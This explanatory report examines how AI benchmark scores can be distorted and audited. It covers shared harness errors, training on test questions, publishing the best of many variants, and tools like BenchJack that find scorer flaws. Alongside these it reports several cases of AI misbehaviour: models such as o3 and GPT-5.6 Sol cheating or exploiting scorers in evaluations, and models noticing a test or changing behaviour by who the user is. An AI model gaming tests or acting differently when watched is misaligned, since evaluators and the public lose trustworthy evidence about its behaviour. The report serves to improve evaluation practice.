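Two evaluators who use the same harness are not fully independent. In early 2023, anyone who downloaded EleutherAI's harness to check Hugging Face's leaderboard would have got the same MMLU score for LLaMA-65B, 48.8 percent, and concluded that the leaderboard was right, even though the harness did not follow the test creators' method. But shared code also meant that one fix could reach everyone. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the test creators' method, and Hugging Face reran its leaderboard.

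Defaults can spread errors in the same way. When Inspect uses a model to grade written answers, the model under test grades its own work unless the operator specifies another. A model that grades its own answers leniently would then get a higher score from every evaluator who kept the default, and reruns would reproduce that score.

A correct rerun may still measure the wrong thing. Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options, so guessing should score about 25 percent, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15 percent over 16 runs. Epoch AI explains that the scorer gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so the test partly measured whether the model could follow formatting instructions. Repeating the test would not show how much science the model knows.

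The choice of tests matters too. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result, then compared the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with others that DeepSeek had left out. It concluded that, overall, V4 trailed the leading US models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. No single rerun could have produced that estimate. CAISI had to choose which tests to include, and its choices are as open to dispute as DeepSeek's.

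### Reading what the model did

Researchers can use a log to see why a score is high or low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts, they saw that it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress.

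The harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

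OpenAI had an interest in finding a fault that lowered its score, and might not have looked as hard for one that raised it. But its explanation was specific enough for others to test, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it.

Transcripts can also undermine a high score. When METR, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model had cheated on some tasks. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. After removing the cheating attempts, METR (2026) had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

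METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the auditee. The harness ran and scored the tasks, but METR had to decide what counted as cheating and what to conclude from the remaining evidence.

Few evaluators have time to read every log. CAISI built an AI tool to search the logs of its own past agent tests, and people then confirmed several cases of successful cheating that it found. Transluce's Docent serves a similar purpose. These tools work only if the evaluator kept the full logs, and an outsider who sees only the final score can't use them.

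### What the international guide asks of evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide for outside evaluators, which addresses many of these problems. The guide recommends keeping complete logs of the model's work and any AI judge's grading, along with the model version, host, code version and settings. It also recommends running several trials per question, reporting the uncertainty, and reading transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. It recommends human spot checks of automatic scores, and these apply to AI transcript readers too.

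The network treats tuning on the final test questions as one of the most common and serious mistakes. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. The remedy is to split the questions into a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. CAISI did something similar when it tested whether attackers could hijack agents running on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It chose the best of 31 attacks on one set of cases and measured that attack's success on another set.

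This protection makes scores on a short test less precise. Twenty percent of GPQA-Diamond is about 40 questions, and scoring on only those raises the standard error at a score of 80 percent from 2.8 points to 6.3. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. A small evaluator might do better to tune on a different test and keep all 198 questions for the final score.

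The guide also tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This would catch a faulty host or a harness that discards reasoning. It could also pull results towards the company's figure if evaluators look for bugs only when their own score is lower. To avoid this, they would need to investigate surprisingly high scores just as carefully and record what they changed.

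*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that some institutes in the network published companion advice. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money first identify the decision their work will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. The network covers agents only briefly and plans further guidance on them. For now, evaluators have the least shared guidance on testing agents, even though their choices affect scores most in those tests.

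## Do public tests make gaming easier?

Publishing a test makes some kinds of gaming easier, because a developer can train a model on public questions or search a public scorer for mistakes. But one of the best-documented cases of gaming in AI depended on private access that the organisers of a ranking gave to a few large companies. Outsiders worked this out partly from data that anyone could collect.

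A test's owner can publish some parts of it and keep others secret. With open code, anyone can read and run the harness and its scorer. With open items, anyone can see the questions and answers. With open thresholds, the auditee knows what score it needs for a pass or a particular grade.

| What is open | How it helps gaming | How it helps outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A developer or model can find mistakes that earn credit for unfinished work | Anyone can find and repair the same mistakes |
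| Items | A model can memorise the answers | Anyone can spot wrong answers and irrelevant questions |
| Thresholds | A developer can stop improving just past the pass mark | Buyers know what a grade means |

### Training on the questions

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have got into a model's training data. It often happens by accident, since developers train on much of the internet. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example from 2023. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems it was given from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, and the recent problems may have been harder, but memorisation is the most likely explanation for such a large gap.

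Partial contamination is harder to notice. Suppose a model can answer 80 percent of a test's 1,000 questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. It gets those 100 right and 720 of the other 900, so it scores 82 percent. That score wouldn't look suspicious, but the extra two points can decide which of two leading models ranks first.

Keeping questions secret reduces the risk of gaming but doesn't remove it. An evaluator who tests a commercial AI model has to send every question in full to the developer's computers, which can store them, whereas students who sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam, forget most of the questions. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people.

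A developer can also train on material that resembles the test without containing its questions. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different shares of Chatbot Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

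Some of that gain could be real, because a company whose customers resemble the Arena's visitors would have a better product. But the same training had limited benefits on other tasks, so a buyer with different needs would get much less improvement than the ranking implied.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A company can raise its score without improving its model at all if it tests many variants and publishes only the best result. Suppose it has ten variants, each of which would get 80 percent right over an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is:

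√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Some variants will score high by luck. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant gets about 1.9 points too many. This excess grows slowly as the number of variants increases and quickly as the test gets shorter.

| Equal variants tried | Excess with 1,000 questions | Excess with 198 questions, as in GPQA-Diamond |
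|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 27 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent, as they would be if each variant answered its own random set of questions. Variants of one model that all answer the same questions tend to miss the same ones, so their scores differ less by luck. If r is the correlation between their errors, the excess in the best score shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten variants would score about one point too high on 1,000 questions, instead of 1.9.

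A company can game a secret test without seeing any of the questions if it can test several variants, see each one's score and withhold the scores it dislikes.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test model variants privately without publishing every variant's score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and ten from Google in the first three months of that year. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that the organisers had told only some developers about the option.

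They then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

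The experiment shows that luck alone could move a model several places in the ranking. It does not estimate how much Meta gained, because the private scores of Meta's variants are unknown. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they disclosed this.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Another remedy is to retest the winner on fresh questions, as CAISI did with the best of its 31 attacks.

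Repeated tuning raises scores through luck more gradually. A developer changes the model, runs the test, and keeps the change if the score rises. Some of the changes they keep will have helped only on those questions, and these harmless-looking gains can add up over dozens of rounds. Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, limits this by basing the final ranking on a hidden set of items.

### Scorers that reward unfinished work

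A model can also get a high score because the scorer is faulty. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an AI system that reads a benchmark's code and looks for ways to earn points without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It found 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

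Many of the flaws came from poor separation between the agent and the scorer. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could find them, and others based scores on results that the agent could alter. BenchJack was looking for such faults, so its success doesn't mean that published scores on those benchmarks are false.

But models sometimes exploit faults without being told to, and their developers may not know. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, did this in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs. They also report that about a quarter of the correct answers behind IQuest-Coder's inflated score were copies of existing solutions.

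Hiding the code would hinder BenchJack, but it is a weak defence against the model under test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents exploit the mechanics of a test, without mentioning evaluation or oversight in their instructions. An agent can come across a weakness by exploring the files and tools it has for the task.

Open code also makes repairs easier. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack a benchmark, fixed the weaknesses it found and attacked again. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. On two of them, BenchJack found no exploitable tasks after at most three rounds of repairs. A different attacker might still find some, but three rounds is little work for a benchmark that many companies quote.

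An evaluator can also publish what the models did. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists every deliberate attempt to exploit the scoring in the leaderboard runs that its makers audited. AI reviewers read each run, and people checked every counted finding against the commands the agent ran. An attempt counts even if the system blocked it. The makers also list eleven borderline cases they did not count, so readers who would include some of them can recalculate the total.

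### Models that recognise the test or the tester

An honest scorer can still give a misleading result if the model behaves better during the test than afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views. The evaluators called the test somewhat clumsy. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being audited.

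A model that had seen a public test in training might recognise it more easily. But secrecy doesn't help if the scenario is unrealistic, and the evaluator's name may matter too. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied that possibility in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude the same tasks while changing the name, email address and job of the apparent user. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

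Claude was slightly more cautious with the well-known AI people. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender.

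The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. No model showed a significant increase.

These results are about who is asking, not whether the model recognises a test. Claude mentioned a possible evaluation in only 1.5 percent of the main trials for which the researchers judged its reasoning. The average effects are too small to change most pass rates much. The effects matter more to an auditor who tests a model from a work account and assumes that customers will get the same behaviour. Conversely, many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real name.

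Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether the user's identity affected its behaviour. In the comparison with Askell, the user's identity appeared in 64 percent of the reasoning records from GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model. It appeared in less than 3 percent of those from the newest GPT and Claude models, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 percent.

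Experts disagree about what auditors should do instead. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and an auditor could use samples to check whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour elsewhere. It would be easier to start by running the same test under several identities and comparing the results.

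### What happened when Italy published its audit rule

Tax authorities usually keep secret how they choose which firms to audit. In 1998 Italy introduced a scheme for small firms and the self-employed that disclosed part of the rule. Shortly before each tax season, the revenue agency released free software called Gerico. A firm entered details such as its costs, staff and premises, and Gerico calculated how much revenue the agency expected it to have. A firm that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits under the scheme, though the agency could still audit it for other reasons.

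*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) studied more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Firms' declarations piled up just above the threshold. In the first four years, a narrow band there contained about 9.6 times as many declarations as the researchers would have expected without the threshold. Firms had probably not changed their actual sales to reach it, because the software came out after the tax year had ended. The pile-up was also larger in places with more tax evasion.

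So firms gamed the public threshold on a large scale, but the government may still have gained. Suppose the threshold is €100,000. A firm with true revenue of €120,000 that would have declared €80,000 now declares €100,000 to avoid an audit. Another firm, with true revenue of €160,000, would have declared €140,000 but now declares €125,000 because it knows its audit risk has fallen. The first firm declares €20,000 more and the second €15,000 less, so the government gains slightly, but it would lose if there were more firms like the second.

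From 2011, Italy gave firms that met the threshold and some other conditions stronger protection from audits and promised to scrutinize the rest more closely. It introduced the change in some sectors before others, which allowed the researchers to compare them. Firms above the threshold became less compliant relative to others, and firms below it became more compliant. Over six years, reported revenues in the affected sectors rose by around 12 percent and gross profits by 16.2 percent.

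The reform made a threshold that was already public more important, so the study does not directly compare a public rule with a secret one. Di Gregorio and colleagues used an economic model to conclude that disclosure worked better. The model assumes, among other things, that an audit always uncovers a firm's true income. In an earlier draft, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) used a different model and estimated that disclosure raised declared revenues by 6.3 to 7.7 percent compared with secret thresholds.

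The Italian result applies only loosely to AI tests. A tax authority collects more money when a firm declares more income, even if the firm still hides some, but a safety evaluator gains nothing when a model's score rises and its behaviour stays the same. Each Italian firm also had its own threshold and learned it late. An AI developer that knows a fixed pass mark can aim for it throughout training, much as bond issuers could use rating agencies' public models to aim for a particular rating.

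Financial auditing combines published thresholds with secret choices about what to test. In Britain, auditors of listed companies publish the materiality threshold they used, the size of error they thought would matter to investors. A manager who reads that last year's figure was £5 million might try to keep each false entry well below it. But auditors add small errors together, and auditing standards require them to make some procedures unpredictable. They might visit a warehouse without notice or test an account they would normally skip.

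Economic theory gives some support to this kind of uncertainty. Truong and colleagues describe a model by Ederer and others (2018) in which an evaluator announces two possible ways of weighting its measures and then picks one at random. An AI developer might then know that either accuracy or resistance to misuse will count most, but not which, so a developer that dislikes risk has to work on both. In the model, this random choice can beat any fully transparent scheme when the developer knows better than the evaluator which goal it finds easier.

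### How secret tests favour insiders

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Few outsiders could inspect the faulty FrontierMath problems, for example. Secrecy can also give an advantage to whoever has privileged access. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7 percent. Private variants widened the gap. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. A company with many private variants could therefore pick its luckiest score and gather more training data.

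Truong and colleagues raise a related concern about organisations that write secret tests, use them to rank models and also sell services to AI companies. Such an organisation could favour paying clients in small ways that nobody outside could check, and an honest one would find it hard to prove that it had not done so.

One proposed solution is to keep the test items secret but publish the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT's owner already does this, keeping live questions confidential while publishing the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing the design would let outsiders argue about whether a test measures the right thing, though they would still have to trust the owner that the answer key is correct.

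### AILuminate's mixture of public and secret parts

AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, is an unusually detailed attempt at such a compromise. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. The test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts how often its replies break the test's published rules. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked.

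Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe which parts are open in the first full version.

| Part | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Harness that sends the prompts and records the replies | Anyone |
| Definitions of the hazards, and rules for judging replies | Anyone |
| 12,000 practice prompts | Anyone for 10 percent of them; the rest on request |
| 12,000 official prompts | Secret |
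| Scorer, a group of AI models | Secret |
| Thresholds for each grade | Anyone |

MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public on its website. Making them public makes little difference to gaming, because developers could already ask for them. The official prompts come from the same pool, so practising on the public ones is fair preparation for the real test.

MLCommons keeps the scorer secret because a developer with a copy could attach it to a chatbot and block every reply the scorer would reject. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, even though some harmful replies would still get through because the scorer makes mistakes. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring those mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues say are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The margin of error around a result can span more than one grade.

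MLCommons's grades for chatbots are mostly relative. A chatbot earns "Excellent" only if no more than 0.1 percent of its replies break the rules. For the other grades, MLCommons compares the chatbot's violation rate with a reference rate based on two of the safest small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Fair" means up to three times. The reference rate should fall as small models improve, so a developer can't rely on last year's pass mark.

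Developers can still tune against the secret parts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the private scorer and a random selection of about half the full set of prompts. Suppose the reference rate is 0.65 percent and a developer has ten variants that each break the rules 1 percent of the time. Each variant's rate is 1.54 times the reference, so each should be graded "Fair". If the practice test has 6,000 prompts and the variants' errors are independent, the luckiest variant will appear to break the rules about 0.8 percent of the time.

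The official grade then depends on how much the two tests overlap. If all 6,000 practice prompts reappear among the 12,000 official ones and the chatbot gives the same replies, its official rate will be about 0.9 percent, or 1.39 times the reference, and it will get "Good" without having improved. If the official prompts are all new, its expected rate returns to 1 percent and it gets "Fair". MLCommons could prevent this form of gaming by keeping the two sets completely separate, or by limiting how often a developer can practise.

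MLCommons has other safeguards. It says developers may not publish practice results, so they can't advertise their luckiest run. They also may not train a chatbot to refuse every question on the test's topics, and the version they advertise must match the one MLCommons tested. MLCommons checks this partly by asking developers for declarations, and it can permanently ban developers for a violation.

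MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can add to the official test to look for signs of tuning. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules on 0.5 percent of 12,000 old prompts but on 2 percent of 1,200 new ones. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the chatbot has adapted to the old prompts or the new ones are harder, and MLCommons could find out which by testing other models on both sets.

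Even a completely secret version of AILuminate would leave important risks untested. It sends one prompt at a time and does not imitate an expert attacker who learns from each reply. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, a tool that adapted its prompts raised its success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A good grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would withstand a determined attacker.

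Outsiders also have to trust MLCommons to keep its secrets from the companies it tests. Staff from Google and Meta helped develop AILuminate, and both companies' models were among the first graded. The companies could also record the official prompts during the test.

A pilot in August 2026 addressed the problem of developers recording test prompts. Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log outside evaluators' prompts, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. For the pilot, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts data in memory. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the replies.

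AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested a Google model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. The work was coordinated with free software from the non-profit OpenMined, as described in its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried the same approach in 2024, but only with a model and questions that were already public. The project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), adds that the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service. Because the company under test owned the computers, the evaluators relied on the encryption.

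The pilot shows that an evaluator can test a private model without revealing the test questions. This method doesn't stop a company from entering ten variants and publishing only the best score, so the evaluator would still need to record and disclose every run.

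## Does the payer influence how the same test is read?

Auditors, like the parties they test, can distort results, and an auditee that pays for the audit may want them to. Three studies from outside AI cover fields with a standard measuring method: factory pollution in India, car emissions in New York, and complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. In each, auditors gave more favourable results when they had business to gain. Only the Indian study changed the auditors' terms in a randomised experiment, so it deserves the most weight.

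### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules for auditors look strict, but audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years and may audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for a false report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories reported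 paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 factories under new terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new terms made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
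- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of a sample of cases. They remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

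To compare accuracy across pollutants, the researchers put every difference on the same scale:

difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

If an auditor reported 140 units of dust, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the difference would be −1 standard deviation. The researchers averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

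Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories still under the old terms. The results didn't go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay, so they show how auditors behaved when they had little reason to expect a check.

The chimney dust readings were the most suspicious. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met it, and 73 percent of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range and 59 percent were above the limit. An auditor who made up a reading would probably choose one just under the limit, because it would pass without standing out.

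The pattern held across all the pollutants. The percentages below are approximate and come from the study's regression results.

| Terms | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms therefore removed about four fifths of the false passes. But for dust, auditors under the new terms still reported 39 percent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

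The result also appears within individual firms, so better auditors volunteering for the new terms can't explain it. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that its readings, taken using the same procedures, were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new terms.

The new terms also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under those terms. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement, which gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened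 closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because part of the fall comes from a few very dirty factories under the old terms. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. More honest auditing also can't help with the factories that file no audit, which were about three in ten in a typical year under either set of terms.

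### Which of the four changes worked?

Every factory under the new terms got all four changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from the effects of random assignment, back-checks or accuracy pay. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, with about 30 of the 473 factories in each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

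They also expected some of the changes to be useless on their own. An auditor who was paid more could still invent the readings. Back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next client. A randomly assigned auditor paid 15,000 rupees couldn't afford the laboratory.

The timing of accuracy pay offers some clues about the separate effects. When it began in the second year, reported pollution under the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old terms, after falling during the first year. The researchers read this as evidence that the accuracy pay mattered. But they had also used each auditor's first-year readings to show how the accuracy score worked, so some auditors may have improved because they now knew that someone could measure their errors.

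After a recent back-check at one factory under the old terms, audit firms reported more accurately at other factories that still chose and paid them. This evidence is more tentative, but if the finding is right, checking the auditor can offset some of the client's influence without changing who pays.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an auditor's terms of work can change its report, and that better reports can change what the auditee does. It is weaker evidence that paying auditors from a central fund would be enough on its own.

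### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, the motorist always pays for the emissions test, and the state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. How easily the motorist can go to another garage varies. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used this variation in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* to study 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010.

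The test leaves little room for opinion. An inspector connects a device to the car's computer, and the car fails if the computer has recorded a fault in the emissions system. But the garage has servicing and repair business at stake as well as the test fee. Servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such revenue as gross profit. Motorists whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

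Bennett and colleagues compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area. Each additional rival test facility within 0.2 miles of a garage raised its pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival eliminated about one failure in 80. The first rival appeared to have about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

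A change in the test rules provides the best evidence that garages were manipulating results. Erasing the fault codes from a car's computer turns off the warning light, but it also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough for its computer to check the emissions system again. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars. Erasing codes was therefore more likely to work on an older car.

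Each nearby competitor raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for older cars, on which cheating was easier, and had almost no effect for newer cars, which were built under a stricter rule. Better-maintained cars or a larger number of honest repairs in busy areas would not easily explain why the effect disappeared for newer cars.

The study also looked at 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of city governments, universities and utilities. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other facilities were nearby. This supports the competition explanation, but the comparison is imperfect. The study's estimates imply that these facilities' pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each neighbour, far more than competition raised them at other facilities, so fleets in crowded areas probably differed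 in some unmeasured way.

Bennett and colleagues did not observe any fraudulent tests, and they acknowledge that their results can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. They also did not compare these tests with ones paid for by someone other than the vehicle's owner. The study suggests that owners have more influence when they can easily go to another garage.

### How banks got AAA ratings

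Before 2008, companies seeking credit ratings could run the rating agencies' software themselves, a complication that matters for free evaluation tools.

This debt came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO borrows money from investors to buy a pool of loans or bonds, then repays the investors from the pool's income. It divides its own debt into tranches, or slices, that take losses in a fixed order. Investors in the safest tranche lose money only after investors in all the other tranches have lost everything. Rating agencies grade the safest debt AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and lower grades.

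A pool of risky loans can legitimately support a large AAA tranche. Suppose a CDO holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and recovers nothing from a loan that defaults. The safest tranche covers 70 percent of the debt, so it loses money only if more than 30 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a million.

But loans tend to go bad together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a recession, and each loan has a 40 percent chance of default in a recession and an 8.4 percent chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 10 percent chance of default overall. But more than 30 loans will almost certainly default in a recession, so the chance of a loss on the "safe" tranche is now about 5 percent. The software's answer depends heavily on the assumption about how closely defaults are linked.

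Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, collected data by hand on 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by company loans. The average loan was rated B+, well below BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. In another sample of such CDOs, the loans were equally weak on average, but about 73 percent of the debt was rated AAA. Pooling can make some of the debt safer than the loans behind it, so these higher ratings don't prove bias. Looking for bias requires comparing the agency's final rating with the result from its own model.

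Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this with 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. The agency's model estimated a loss rate that the pool was extremely unlikely to exceed. For the agency Fitch, "extremely unlikely" meant a chance of no more than 0.08 percent over seven years. The model then implied a maximum size for the AAA tranche:

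largest AAA share = 1 − loss rate in the AAA scenario

If that loss rate was 30 percent, up to 70 percent of the debt could be AAA. Griffin and Tang subtracted the model's figure from the share that actually received AAA and called the difference the adjustment.

| CDOs | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the smallest share in the model | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
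| All 916 | About 63% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the largest share in the model | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84 percent of cases, and the CDOs that looked worst in the model received the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, a typical CDO with $1 billion of debt could sell $694 million as AAA, although the model supported $426 million.

The agency also applied its own default standards leniently. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA ratings in the sample met only its standard for AA. This added about 2.7 points of AAA debt, less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the AAA tranches would have earned a BBB rating on average.

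### Gaming the model and bending the judgment

The issuer paid for the final rating, usually through the bank that arranged the CDO. The bank could use the agency's software for free, so it often knew the model's result before asking for a rating. It could swap loans or change the size of a tranche until the CDO just passed. It could then discuss the agency's assumptions with the analysts, and if they couldn't agree, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

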